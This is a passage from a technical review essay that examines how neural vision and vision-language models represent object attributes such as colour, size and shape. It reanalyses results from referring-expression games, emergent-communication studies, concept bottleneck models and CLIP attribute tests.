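Künkele and Dobnik conclude that size was the hardest attribute to learn across all tasks, followed by colour. But they give separate scores for each attribute only for this task, and those scores combine two abilities. For size, the sender has to decide whether the phrase needs a size word and, if so, whether that word is "small" or "large".

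Künkele and Dobnik, in *Referring as a collaborative process*, a short abstract in SemDial's *Proceedings of the 27th Workshop On the Semantics and Pragmatics of Dialogue* (2023), describe the order of attributes as shape, then colour, then size. In their example, a small red cube next to a large red cube is "the small red cube". (Dale and Reiter's original algorithm would skip "red" because it wouldn't rule out the other cube.) Under this rule, a phrase contains a size word exactly when some distractor has both the target's shape and its colour. To decide whether to mention size, the sender must check the shape and colour of every other object but doesn't need to know their sizes.

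The published percentages make it possible to separate the two kinds of error. They are ratios of whole numbers, and they fit a test set of 2,000 scenes so well that the words and blanks add up exactly. Künkele and Dobnik don't give the counts themselves, so these are a reconstruction:

| Size and colour words | Dale-2 | Dale-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the algorithm | 906 | 2,371 |
| Correct | 886 | 1,982 |
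| Left out | 11 | 298 |
| Wrong value, such as "small" for "large" | 9 | 91 |
| Added where the slot should be blank | 7 | 251 |

On Dale-5 the sender made 549 errors about whether to mention an attribute and only 91 about its value. The algorithm required a size word in 772 scenes, and the sender gave the right one in 495. When the sender produced a required size word, it was right at least 84% of the time (495 of 586 scenes, if all 91 wrong values were sizes). The true figure is probably higher, because some of the 91 were presumably colours. On CLEVR color, the sender never erred about which attributes to mention, but it named the wrong colour about 7% of the time.

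The Dale-2 results also show that size isn't missing from the features. With the same encoder, the sender produced the right size word in 234 of the 244 scenes that required one. Rare training examples don't explain the Dale-5 result either, since size words are about three times as common in Dale-5 as in Dale-2.

The SemDial abstract describes fixed-size boxes around each object's centre, which preserve how large the object appears. If the experimenters had instead fitted each crop to its object and then enlarged it to a standard format, a small cube and a large cube would have looked much the same, and the crops would have lost the size difference. The 2025 paper doesn't specify its boxes, but the 234 correct sizes on Dale-2 make it fairly safe to infer that they were the same.

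The receiver's scores also suggest that size is readable. By the same reconstruction, 38.6% of Dale-5 phrases mention size, and in those scenes at least one distractor matches the target in everything except size. A receiver that used shape and colour perfectly but could not use size would score at most 61.4% + 19.3%, or about 81%, if it divided its probability between the lookalikes. It would reach about 85% if it guessed between them as well as the baseline does on Dale-2. The actual receiver scored 92%, so it most likely used the size words. Dale-2 would not have revealed this, because only 12.2% of its phrases mention size and a receiver that could not use size could still score about 94% there, close to the 95% that Künkele and Dobnik measured.

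The low score for size is therefore weak evidence that the network has trouble with size, and even weaker evidence for their suggestion that people and neural networks have quite different learning biases. A cleaner test would train the sender to name all three attributes every time. This would remove the choice of which attributes to mention, so any remaining errors would be about the attributes themselves.

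### Learning what to mention from puzzle boards

Two years earlier, Sadler and Schlangen had studied directly whether a network can learn the incremental algorithm's choices from examples. Their boards hold four to ten puzzle pieces, each with one of 12 shapes, 12 colours and 9 rough positions. The network receives a picture of the board with a box around the target and has to produce the algorithm's instruction, such as "Take the blue piece". The algorithm tries colour first, then shape, then position. Its instructions fall into seven types, depending on which of the three attributes they mention.

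They compared two ways of presenting the board. In the plain version, the network gets the whole board as one image, together with an enlarged crop of the target. In the other version, which they describe as adding a detection step, the network gets every piece as a separate crop, with its size and location and a marker that distinguishes the target from the distractors. The table gives the share of instructions that matched the algorithm's exactly, after training on the boards with an even spread of expressions:

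| Model | Familiar pieces | New colour for a shape | New position for a piece | New expression type for a piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, whole board | 31% | 24% | 24% | 4% |
| Transformer, whole board | 53% | 53% | 51% | 33% |
| Linear classifier, separate pieces | 76% | 40% | 44% | 14% |
| Transformer, separate pieces | 91% | 91% | 91% | 92% |

(A transformer is a network that can compare the parts of its input with one another through a mechanism called attention.)

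Separating the pieces raised the transformer's score from 53% to 91%. Everything in the crops was already visible on the board, so the detection step added almost no information in Shannon's sense. It increased the usable information by putting the pieces in a form that the network could compare. Someone who had tested only the plain transformer might have concluded wrongly, or at least prematurely, that it couldn't recognise colours and shapes well enough.

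Sadler and Schlangen then replaced parts of the best model's input with random noise. Its score fell to 1% without the appearance of the pieces and to 2% without the marker for the target, but it still scored 44% without sizes and locations. Three of the seven expression types (43%) don't mention position, so the model had probably lost its ability to name positions and kept nearly everything else.

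Künkele and Dobnik's sender also gets separate crops but reached only 69% on Dale-5, so separating the objects is evidently not enough. The sender joins the crops and compresses them with linear layers, which makes it more like Sadler and Schlangen's linear classifier than their transformer. That classifier did moderately well on familiar pieces and poorly on new ones, though it trained on the same boards as the transformer. This fits the idea that comparing the five objects in Dale-5 is harder than recognising each one. The two projects are only loosely comparable, however, because the puzzle pieces are flat and brightly coloured, and Sadler and Schlangen adjusted their encoder during training and had 128,526 training examples, compared with perhaps 8,000 scenes for Dale-5.

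The mix of phrases in training mattered as much as the detection step. When the best model was trained on randomly filled boards instead, it matched only 29% of the instructions in the same balanced test. Models trained on those boards rarely learned to output anything but colour, or colour and shape. Such a network may never output "top left" even if the position of every piece is easy to read from its features.

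### Clues in the scenes themselves

Künkele and Dobnik's baseline beat an even split among the objects on all three datasets, without any useful message. The uniqueness of the target can explain part of this. If a CLEVR color scene has two red cylinders, two blue, two green and one brown, the target must be the brown one, because it never shares its colour with a distractor. A network can learn this rule from pixels alone. In most scenes several colours occur only once, which leaves some guessing. If six distractors take their colours at random from the seven that the target doesn't have, an observer who knows the rule will find the target about 31% of the time, compared with 14% for picking an object at random.

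On Dale-5 the best clue may be size. The reconstructed word counts fit a simple recipe, in which each distractor shares none, one or two of the target's attributes with equal probability. The recipe predicts a colour word in 80.2% of Dale-5 phrases and a size word in 37.6%, and the reconstruction gives 80.0% and 38.6%. If this is how the generator works, a distractor has the target's size only a third of the time, and the target tends to be the odd one out. When one object is small and the other four are large, the small one is the target with probability

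(2/3)⁴ / [(2/3)⁴ + 4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3)] = 16/24 = 2/3.

An observer who looked only at sizes would pick the target about 40% of the time across all scenes, twice as often as by chance. A baseline that does this already uses one of the attributes in question, so subtracting its score from the score with the phrase understates how much attribute information the features contain.

The baseline scored 62% on Dale-2, even though neither clue exists there, since both objects are unique and each resembles the other equally. Appearance is an unlikely reason. In the game that the SemDial abstract describes, the receiver chose between randomly ordered crops of the objects without knowing where they had been, and a configuration that failed to communicate scored exactly 50% on Dale-2. The extra 12 points more likely come from location or from the scoring. The generator may tend to put targets and distractors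 in different places, for instance if it always places the target first. Also, when two objects are close together, their 3 × 3 blocks can overlap, and a receiver that puts all its probability on the shared regions gets a perfect score whichever object is the target.

Cropping also lowers scores, including those with a phrase. The images measure 480 × 320 pixels, and ResNet-101 receives only a square from the centre, which removes at least a third of the width. Künkele and Dobnik found that in some failures the target lay outside the square. In others it was visible, but the receiver divided its probability about equally between the target and a distractor that shared several of its attributes. In two of the examples they show, the confused objects had the same shape and size, so the receiver missed a difference in colour.

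### Messages that the networks invent

Künkele and Dobnik kept human phrases and one-hot codes out of the language game, so the sender and receiver had to agree on a code by trial and error, and they often failed. Of the 20 combinations of message length and vocabulary size, 17 clearly beat the baseline on Dale-2, five did on Dale-5, and only two did on CLEVR color. Some combinations with short messages scored below the baseline, including one that scored 33.64% on CLEVR color, 8 points lower.

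These failures show how little we can infer about features from a missing gain. On CLEVR color, the sender could name the target's colour 93% of the time after training on phrases, and a larger version of the receiver could find the target from its colour with a score of 95%. The necessary information was available on both sides, but in 18 of 20 cases the two networks didn't find a code for it. On Dale-2, two combinations improved only after 70,000 and 105,000 games, so they would have counted as failures in a shorter experiment.

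High scores with invented messages are hard to interpret for a different reason. One combination reached 92.27% on Dale-2 with a vocabulary of two symbols and messages of at most two symbols. Künkele and Dobnik treat this vocabulary as having only one usable symbol, presumably because the other ends the message. In that case messages can differ only in length, so the sender has at most three, far too few to name eight colours. But choosing between two objects takes only one bit. The sender could signal whether the target is higher or lower than the distractor on some scale, such as brightness, and the receiver's dot product is well suited to picking the object at either end. The networks could therefore do very well on Dale-2 without any code for shape, colour or size.

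In the SemDial abstract, Künkele and Dobnik expected the invented vocabulary to resemble human categories, because the objects differed in properties that people also distinguish. Their networks reached 95% accuracy on Dale-2 with only ten symbols, although there are 48 combinations of attributes. The researchers took this as a hint that the sender mentioned only what set the target apart. This is weak evidence, because the messages were sequences, and ten symbols can form many more than ten sequences. On Dale-5, accuracy in the same game was between 23% and 41%, where chance is 20%.

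Künkele's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, *Emergence of Referring Expressions Through Language Games*, analysed the invented languages and found little support for the expectation. The invented expressions matched English ones very little, although the two shared some features, such as using certain attributes consistently more often than others. The same frozen features can therefore support accurate pointing both with English attribute words and with a code that barely resembles them.

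## Attribute codes compared with pixels

Künkele and Dobnik's networks always worked from images. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used a similar game in two versions, one with images and one with ready-made lists of attributes. In both versions, a speaker network invents messages about a target object, and a listener network uses them to pick the target from several candidates.

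### Games with lists and games with images

The symbolic version uses 463 everyday concepts, such as "cat" and "sofa", which people had annotated with 573 attributes, such as having a tail or being black. It represents each one as a vector with one slot per attribute, and on average 11 slots contain a 1.

The pixel version used rendered scenes, each containing a single object in one of eight colours and one of five shapes. The object's position and the floor's colour varied. The vision networks started from random weights and learned only from whether the listener picked the right image. In games C and D, the speaker and the listener saw the target in different places, and game D also balanced the numbers of colours and shapes.

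| Game | Candidates | Different messages | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new items | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, up to 2 symbols | 5 | 31 | 92.0% | 74.2% | 0.13 |
| Lists, up to 5 symbols | 5 | 293 | 98.2% | 76.8% | 0.16 |
| Lists, up to 10 symbols | 5 | 355 | 98.5% | 81.6% | 0.26 |
| Images, game A | 20 | 1,068 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 0.13 |
| Images, game B | 2 | 13 | 93.2% | 93.4% | 0.006 |
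| Images, game C | 2 | 8 | 86.0% | 85.7% | 0.07 |
| Images, game D | 2 | 5 | 90.4% | 89.9% | 0.06 |

Topographic similarity measures whether similar objects get similar messages. It is the rank correlation between attribute similarity and message similarity over all pairs of objects. Its maximum is 1, and 0 means no relation.

Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that networks struggle to produce structured messages from pixels because they must first separate the properties that vary between objects. The figures fit that conclusion, but they don't amount to a gain in the sense used here. The symbolic and pixel versions differ in their objects, the number of candidates and the attributes that define similarity, and game A does as well as the symbolic game with the shortest messages. Even a speaker with random weights gave similar lists somewhat similar messages, so some of the structure passes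 from input to output without learning. The accuracies aren't comparable either, because the new items in the symbolic game were unfamiliar concepts, while those in the pixel games were probably new pictures of familiar combinations.

A simulation in the same paper gives more evidence about what the pixel networks used. Its guesser knows some of the target's attributes perfectly, rules out every candidate that doesn't match them, and picks at random from the rest.

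| What the guesser knows | Game A | Game D |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 37.2% | 89.6% |
| Shape | 24.8% | 89.2% |
| Colour and shape | 80.4% | 98.5% |
| Rough position and shape | 92.1% | – |
| Rough position and colour | 95.6% | – |
| (The trained networks, on new images) | 93.6% | 89.9% |

In game A, the networks beat a guesser with perfect knowledge of colour and shape, so they must have communicated something else. This was largely position. The beginning of a message encoded the horizontal coordinate and the end encoded the vertical one. In game D, the five messages matched the five colours exactly, and the networks scored about as well as knowledge of colour alone allows. Using shape too could have added almost 9 points.

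Linear probes on the speaker's features showed the same dependence on the game. In game D, they recovered colour 82.0% of the time and shape 47.1%. In game A, they recovered shape 90.2% of the time and colour 24.7%. The speaker had the same architecture and saw the same kind of scene in both games, so whether it encoded colour depended on what the game rewarded.

Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, ran a more controlled comparison, varying only the features while keeping the objects and the game fixed. They pretrained vision networks to classify 64 objects (four colours, four sizes and four shapes), but spread part of each training label across the objects that shared one attribute. In the colour condition, the label for a tiny red cube assigned 0.4 to that object and 0.04 to each of the other 15 red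 objects, which made the networks' features for red objects more similar. All the networks still classified more than 97% of new images correctly, so each had the information to tell the objects apart, but the bias affected which attributes they communicated. Communication also affected vision. When the messages divided the objects by some attribute, networks that adapted their vision during the game came to represent that attribute more accurately.

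### Learning attributes from differences

Attribute labels can also serve as training targets, which the network predicts from pixels. In *The red one!* (2016), Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni trained a network only on which attributes distinguish one object from another, for example that having a tail distinguishes a cat from a sofa. The network never received a list of any single object's attributes.

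The discriminative attribute network takes two photographs. A frozen VGG-19 encoder turns each into 4,096 features, and a shared trainable matrix turns those features into 573 numbers, one per attribute. For each attribute, a small network then compares the two photographs' numbers and predicts whether the objects differ in that attribute. The training set had about 70,000 pairs of concepts, and the test used concepts that were not in it. An ordinary classifier trained directly on the attribute lists served as a comparison.

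| Task and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which attributes differ between two objects** | | | |
| Discriminative attribute network | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Classifier trained on attribute lists | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Network without the attribute layer | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Random guessing | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| **Which attributes an object has** | | | |
| Discriminative attribute network | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
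| Classifier trained on attribute lists | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Random guessing | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The network did at least as well as the classifier on both tasks. It had no attribute labels, but the differences it was trained on came from the attribute lists and preserve nearly all the information in them. If a cat has a tail, and a cat and a sofa differ in that attribute, then a sofa has no tail. Because the training pairs covered all combinations of the training concepts, one concept's list would be enough to reconstruct all the others. The differences omit only one yes-or-no fact per attribute, 573 bits in total.

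That missing bit is whether a number means having a tail or lacking one, because both versions predict the differences equally well. The F1 of 0.61 shows that the network mostly learned the human version. This is probably because most attributes are rare and the same network compares all of them, so a reversed attribute would not fit the pattern of the others.

The result is still good evidence about VGG-19, because a linear map was enough to recover many attributes of unfamiliar concepts from its features, though an F1 of 0.61 is far from perfect. Some of the errors are probably in the labels, which describe apples in general as green even when the apple in the photograph is red. Removing the attribute layer lowered the network's F1 for differences from 0.56 to 0.43, even though the pixels and training labels were the same.

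### A table in place of features

CLEVR allows a more radical version of the comparison, in which a table of attributes replaces the image altogether. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a question-answering system that works in three steps:

1. A scene parser finds the objects in the image and writes a row for each, with its shape, size, colour, material and position.
2. A question parser turns the question into a small program, such as "keep the large objects, keep the cylinders, report the colour".
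3. Ordinary Python code runs the program on the table.

The scene parser was trained on 4,000 rendered images with true attributes and object masks. At test time, it fills in the table of attributes from pixels, so the system uses predicted attributes rather than true ones.

The system built by Yi and colleagues, which reasons over a table of object attributes, answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly. MAC, a network that reasons over image features without such a table, had already reached 98.9%, which left little room for improvement. The score also depended heavily on the question parser. When Yi and colleagues started the parser's training with 90 example programs instead of 270, the system scored 74.4%. The scene parser was just as good in that case, so the lower score is not evidence that attribute tables are worse than features.

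One version of CLEVR restricts the palettes so that cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and test. The system again scored 99.8% on the familiar palettes, but it fell to 63.9% on the swapped ones, where four networks without a table scored between 68.7% and 78.8%. Yi and colleagues traced the failure to the scene parser, which had learned to classify shape from colour. As a result, the entries for cubes and cylinders in the table's "shape" column depended partly on colour.

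The parser's output code may have contributed. For ordinary CLEVR, its object detector has 48 classes, one for each combination of shape, colour and material, such as "blue rubber cube". With the restricted palettes, 16 of those combinations never occur in training. If Yi and colleagues kept the same classes for this test, the detector had almost no way to learn to output "red rubber cube", however well its features separated red from blue and cubes from cylinders.

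Recognising shape with a separate network given only greyscale images fixed the problem. The system then scored 98.4% on the swapped palettes without training on them. Shape was therefore easy to read from the pixels, and the original parser had learned a shortcut.

### Predicted and true attributes in photographs

Photographs don't come with attribute labels, so researchers have often taken them from what people wrote about the images. In *What Value Do Explicit High Level Concepts Have in Vision to Language Problems?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2015) chose 256 common words from the captions of MS COCO, a large photograph collection. They call these words attributes, but the list includes objects and actions, such as "bag" and "ride". They trained a network to predict the words from an image and fed its 256 scores to an LSTM that writes a caption or answers a question.

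Their baselines gave the LSTM image features instead. In the table, CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches the ones people wrote for the same image, and COCO-QA is a set of questions with one-word answers.

| Input to the LSTM | Captions (CIDEr) | COCO-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Features from VGG, trained to classify photographs | 0.56 | 50.73% |
| Features from VGG, trained further on the 256 words | 0.73 | 58.34% |
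| Scores from linear classifiers on those further-trained features | 0.82 | – |
| Scores from a network that also looks at regions of the image | 0.94 | 61.38% |
| True attributes | 1.07 | 67.66% |

On COCO-QA, the LSTM scored about 17 points higher with true attributes than with plain features. Nearly 8 of those points came from training VGG on the attribute words, before the LSTM was given any explicit attributes. Another 3 came from replacing the features with predicted attribute scores, and only the remaining 6 came from using true labels.

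The attribute scores are predicted from the pixels, so they add no new information about the image. They help because of the extra training and because they put the information in a form that the LSTM can use. The clearest evidence comes from the linear classifiers, which reduce 4,096 features to 256 scores. This can only discard information, yet the captions improved from 0.73 to 0.82. The features already held attribute information that a linear classifier could extract, but the LSTM didn't extract it well enough on its own.

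For captioning, the extra training of the attribute predictor added a new objective but required no new annotations, since the 256 words came from the captions that the LSTM was learning to write. When Wu and colleagues gave the LSTM both the features and the scores, the captions were worse than with the scores alone (0.71 compared with 0.74 on BLEU-1, another measure of overlap with human captions). An ideal reader would have ignored the superfluous features, so the drop is a problem of training, and a negative gain can therefore be misleading.

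The gain from true labels is harder to interpret because the labels come from the test image's own captions. CIDEr compares the system's caption with those same captions, so the true labels supply some of the words that raise the score. The answers in COCO-QA are objects, numbers, colours and locations, and some of them may well appear in the attribute vector too. The last 6 points are therefore a poor estimate of what the network failed to detect.

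On VQA, a larger set of more varied questions, the predicted scores reached 55.84% and the further-trained features 55.34%. Making the attributes explicit added only half a point here, and most of its benefit on COCO-QA may have come from how well the 256 caption words suited that dataset's questions.

A vector for the whole image also doesn't show which object is red. *Referring Expression Generation and Comprehension via Attributes* (Liu, Wang and Yang, 2017) predicted 600 attributes separately for each boxed object. The attributes were again words people had used, this time in referring expressions. One network received the target's features, location and predicted attributes, and was trained to write an expression that singled out the target. The box already identified the target, so the attributes served as supplementary labels.

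Two people then read each expression and clicked on the object they thought it meant. An expression counted as correct only if both found the target. In the RefCOCO+ collection, players couldn't use location words.

| Images | Without attributes | With predicted attributes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, people | 66% | 73% | 7 |
| RefCOCO, other objects | 65% | 69% | 4 |
| RefCOCO+, people | 34% | 39% | 5 |
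| RefCOCO+, other objects | 34% | 38% | 4 |

Each row covers only 100 targets, so any one of these gains could be due to chance, but all four rows show one, and most of the automatic measures also improve. As in Wu and colleagues' captioning experiment, the attribute labels came from the same kind of text that the generator learned to write, and the gain shows that the generator didn't learn everything it could from the features and expressions alone.

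Liu and colleagues also measured how often their predictor recovered the words that people had used. Recall was between 0.78 and 0.87 for colours, but only 0.37 for "round" and 0.25 for "square". The low recall for shapes may come from the training labels rather than from a lack of shape information in the features. People rarely call things square, so the training data label most square objects as not square, and a predictor trained on those labels will tend not to use the word. The recall figures also come from the training images and don't measure how often the predictor used a word wrongly.

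### Replacing one attribute inside a model

In these experiments, comparing predicted with true attributes requires two models. With a concept bottleneck model, one is enough, because it predicts attributes (called concepts in this literature) from the image and computes its answer from those attributes alone. An experimenter can therefore replace a predicted attribute with its true value and see how this affects the answer.

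*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) made this approach popular with two tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species from photographs through 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays through ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs.

Koh and colleagues used one part of the model, *g*, to predict the attributes and another, *f*, to predict the answer from them. They trained these parts in three ways. For the independent model, they trained *f* on the true attributes. For the sequential model, they trained *g* first and then trained *f* on its predictions. For the joint model, they trained both at once, using a weight λ to set how much accurate attributes mattered compared with accurate answers. A standard network did not use the attributes, and a multitask network learned to predict them as a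 side task but did not have to use them for its answer.

| Bird model | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |
| Multitask | 16.2% | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |

The side task lowered the error by just over a point, so the network learned something from the attribute labels that it hadn't learned from species labels alone. Sending everything through the 112 attributes raised the error by 2 to 7 points. The standard network evidently used information that the attributes omit or that *g* couldn't predict reliably. Some of that information probably came from the background. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scenery, then shuffled the scenery for the test, the standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the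 joint bottleneck 48.2%.

In a test-time intervention, the model first predicts the attributes ĉ = *g*(x) from the image x, in the notation of *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). The experimenter then replaces the predicted values of a chosen set S of attributes with the true ones, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs *f* on the result.

Take a made-up model that distinguishes red-winged blackbirds from crows with three attributes: black feathers, a red patch on the wing and a small body. Suppose that *f* computes the score

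s = 0 × black + 4 × red patch + 1 × small − 2.5

and that the probability of "blackbird" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The photograph shows a blackbird, but the red patch is in shadow, and *g* outputs 0.9 for black, 0.2 for the red patch and 0.7 for small. The score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2.5 = −1, so the probability of "blackbird" is 27% and the model answers "crow". Now replace 0.2 with the true value, 1. The score becomes 4 + 0.7 − 2.5 = 2.2, the probability rises to 90% and the answer is right. The loss on this image falls from 1.89 to 0.15 bits.

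The score rose by 4 × (1 − 0.2) = 3.2. With a linear *f*, an intervention changes the score by the attribute's weight times the error in its predicted value. A large gain therefore means *g* got the attribute wrong and *f* relies on it. A gain of zero can mean *g* was already right or *f* doesn't use the attribute. For example, correcting a wrong prediction about the black feathers would have changed nothing, because both species are black.

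As with other supplementary labels, we can't tell from the gain whether an earlier layer of *g* contained the red patch clearly. The gain also differs from that of training a model with attributes, because *f* isn't retrained here. True values may therefore make its answer worse, despite adding information, if they don't resemble the predictions it was trained on.

On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting all ten helped the independent model most, as expected, since its *f* had been trained on true values. Once every sign is corrected, *f* receives no input that depends on the pixels, so the remaining error measures how well the signs predict the grade without the image. They should predict it, because radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. The evidence about vision is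 the gap between that remaining error and the model's error before any corrections.

For birds, the true attributes also carry information about the species, because Koh and colleagues replaced the noisy annotations with a majority vote for each species. If most crows have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. An intervention on a photograph of an unusually brown crow then gives the model the typical attributes of crows, which is as much a hint about the species as a correction of the attributes it predicted. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that this makes their results optimistic, and they intervened only on visible parts of the bird.

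### Information that leaks through the scores

Interventions can also lower accuracy, because a predicted score may carry information beyond the attribute it is named after. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens through the single attribute "black wings". Both species have black wings, so the true value is always 1 and can't distinguish them. But a jointly trained *g* could output 0.8 for crows and 0.95 for ravens, and *f* could answer "raven" whenever the score exceeds 0.9. The model would classify every bird correctly, and its attribute predictions would also look perfect, since both scores round to 1. Replacing the scores with the true value would make *f* answer "raven" for every bird, and accuracy would drop to 50%.

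A slot can predict its attribute accurately and still contain other information, a problem researchers call leakage. Leakage may explain why the error of one of Koh and colleagues' X-ray models, a joint model with a small λ, rose slightly when they replaced its predicted attributes with the true values. They attributed the rise to a poor match between the model's internal scores and the true attributes.

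*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to reduce leakage with a training penalty that limits how much information the attribute scores carry. With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as the experimenters corrected more groups of attributes, which the paper takes as a sign of minimal leakage. This is some evidence, because a model like the crow-and-raven one would become less accurate as its attributes were corrected. But accuracy can rise steadily despite leakage if the true attributes reveal enough about the answer to outweigh the loss of leaked information. The paper also measures leakage directly on the bird photographs, which is the better test.

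*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) intervenes by raising the score of every attribute that the labels mark as present in an image. Raising any set of scores might improve accuracy, so a control permutes the labels while keeping the number of attributes per image and the overall frequency of each attribute. If the permuted labels improve accuracy less than the real ones, the improvement depends on which attributes the labels mark as present. The control can't show that the labels correct the model's perception, because permuting them also destroys any information they carry about the class. Labels that only hint at the class would also improve accuracy more than their permuted versions.

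There is still no agreed way to choose which attributes to correct or how to enter the true values, as *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also notes. In the joint and sequential bird models, Koh and colleagues had to replace raw scores, which have no natural "true" value, so they used the 5th or 95th percentile of the training scores. A joint model that passed probabilities to *f* responded better to interventions but got more birds wrong without them (22.4% compared with 19.9%).

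Most bottlenecks for natural photographs also use one list of attributes for the whole image, which is enough for a single bird but not for a scene with several objects. In *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2025) compute a list for the image and another for each detected object, then combine them, for example by adding them up, counting how often each attribute occurs, or joining them end to end. They report higher accuracy than with ordinary bottlenecks.

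These ways of combining the objects' attribute lists differ in whether they preserve binding, meaning which attributes belong to the same object. Adding up the lists for a red cube and a blue sphere gives one red, one blue, one cube and one sphere, the same result as for a blue cube and a red sphere. Counting has the same problem. Joining the lists end to end keeps each colour with its shape, but the input to *f* then grows with every object, and *f* has to learn what "red" means separately for each position in the list.

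## Attributes supplied in captions and prompts

A sentence can show which attributes belong to which object without a separate set of slots for each object. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", word order pairs each colour with its shape. However, a network needs a text encoder to turn the words into vectors, and researchers usually use one already trained on a large amount of text. The word "yellow" therefore carries associations from that training, unlike a slot in a one-hot code.

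Those associations affect how much information an attribute word can add. If the encoder already links bananas with yellow, "a yellow banana" and "a banana" may produce nearly the same vector. Adding "yellow" would then hardly change a model's score, even if the model's image features represented colour perfectly. A model trained on captions can also learn that an unmentioned colour is probably the usual one, because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow but often mention that one is green.

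Text vectors also tend to lie close together. In *Investigating Anisotropy in Visual Grounding under Controlled Counterfactual Perturbations*, Lombardo, Maiorana and colleagues (2026) studied two grounding models, which locate the object a phrase describes. They measured the cosine similarity of 50,000 random pairs of phrases from RefCOCO+, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.88 for the model that uses BERT and 0.38 for the model that uses CLIP's text encoder. For comparison, the 13-slot codes of two random CLEVR objects have an average similarity of about 0.32.

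An encoder can preserve the distinctions even when the average similarity between its vectors is high, since later layers can subtract whatever all the vectors share. Lombardo and colleagues tested whether similar vectors make grounding models fail to respond to a change of wording. The correlation between similarity and that failure was never higher than 0.125.

### Removing and swapping attribute words

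Suppose a model is asked to locate a red car using the phrase "a red car", "a car" or "a blue car". If its score falls when the adjective is removed, and falls further when the adjective is wrong, the model responds to the word's meaning. If a wrong adjective works as well as the right one and both beat "a car", the model may do better with longer phrases. If all three phrases give the same score, the model either ignores the adjective or doesn't need it. For example, when a photograph contains only one car, pointing to it is a reasonable response even to "a blue car".

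In *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models*, Buettner and Kovashka (2023) ran this test on OVR-CNN, a model trained on captioned photographs to match words with image regions. They used a version in which the vector for "car" depends on the words around it, so that "red" can affect where the model places the car. They then replaced the adjectives with either plausible ones, which other captions used for the same kind of object ("a rotten banana" for "a yellow banana"), or random ones from any caption. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the predicted boxes overlap the true ones.

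Removing or changing the adjectives made little difference, with at most 0.13 points between any two conditions. Buettner and Kovashka then trained the model to score real captions higher than negative captions, which were copies with an adjective or a noun replaced. After this training, plausible adjective replacements lowered performance by 1.36 points and random ones by 1.57.

These drops probably understate the effect, for two reasons. First, some of the changed captions were still true, since a yellow banana may also be rotten. In a check of 100 samples, 84% of the plausible replacements and 92% of the random ones were wrong. If only wrong captions lower the score, the corrected drops are about 1.6 and 1.7 points, so the two kinds of replacement are practically equal. Second, only 1,294 of the 5,000 test captions had an adjective attached to one of the object categories in the test.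 The others were the same in every condition, which may have diluted the effect by a factor of up to four. Even then, the original gap of 0.13 points would grow to only about half a point, so the conclusion that the version not trained for this ignored the adjectives is still fairly well supported.

Removing adjectives from the captions used to train OVR-CNN lowered its object detection score by at most 0.36 points. This is weak evidence about whether its features encode attributes, because a model can detect cars without encoding their colours.

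In a different test, CLIP sorted photographs into 1,000 categories using descriptions written by GPT-3, such as "a toucan which has a large, brightly colored bill". Removing or changing the adjectives hardly affected accuracy when each category had several short descriptions, but changing them lowered it by 4.1 points when each had one longer sentence. Replacing the category's name with "an object" lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 points.

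Buettner and Kovashka take this as evidence that CLIP makes little use of attribute descriptions, but its image features could still encode the attributes. The name "toucan" already implies a bright bill, so mentioning the bill may add nothing to the prompt. Without the name, even a model that recognised colours and shapes perfectly would struggle to choose among 1,000 categories, many of which share the same few attributes.

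They also ran a search task, which is more informative. CLIP received a phrase such as "red car" and ranked about 14,300 boxed objects, with cars of other colours counted as wrong. Of the 323 phrases, 273 named a colour, 42 a material and 8 a pattern. The top-ranked object was correct for 48.9% of the phrases. That rose to 57.6% after further training on captioned photographs with random captions as negatives, and to 60.1% when the negatives differed from the true caption by a random adjective. The phrase is used here to select objects, and colour often separates right answers from wrong ones. The score for "car" alone would show how much of the 48.9% comes from the noun.

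### Accuracy by type of attribute

Rendered scenes make it easier to test which attribute words a model follows. *CLEVR-Ref+* groups expressions by the attributes they mention and compares a model's average score on expressions that include a given attribute with its average score on those that don't. The expressions can mention colour, size, shape, material, visibility ("the partially visible red object") and ordinality ("the third sphere from left").

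The two models that choose among candidate boxes did better when the expression mentioned colour, shape or visibility. Most of the differences were smaller for the two models that mark the target's pixels. All four models did worst on expressions with ordinality. RMI, one of the pixel-marking models, had an intersection over union of 0.91 on expressions without ordinality and 0.27 on expressions with it.

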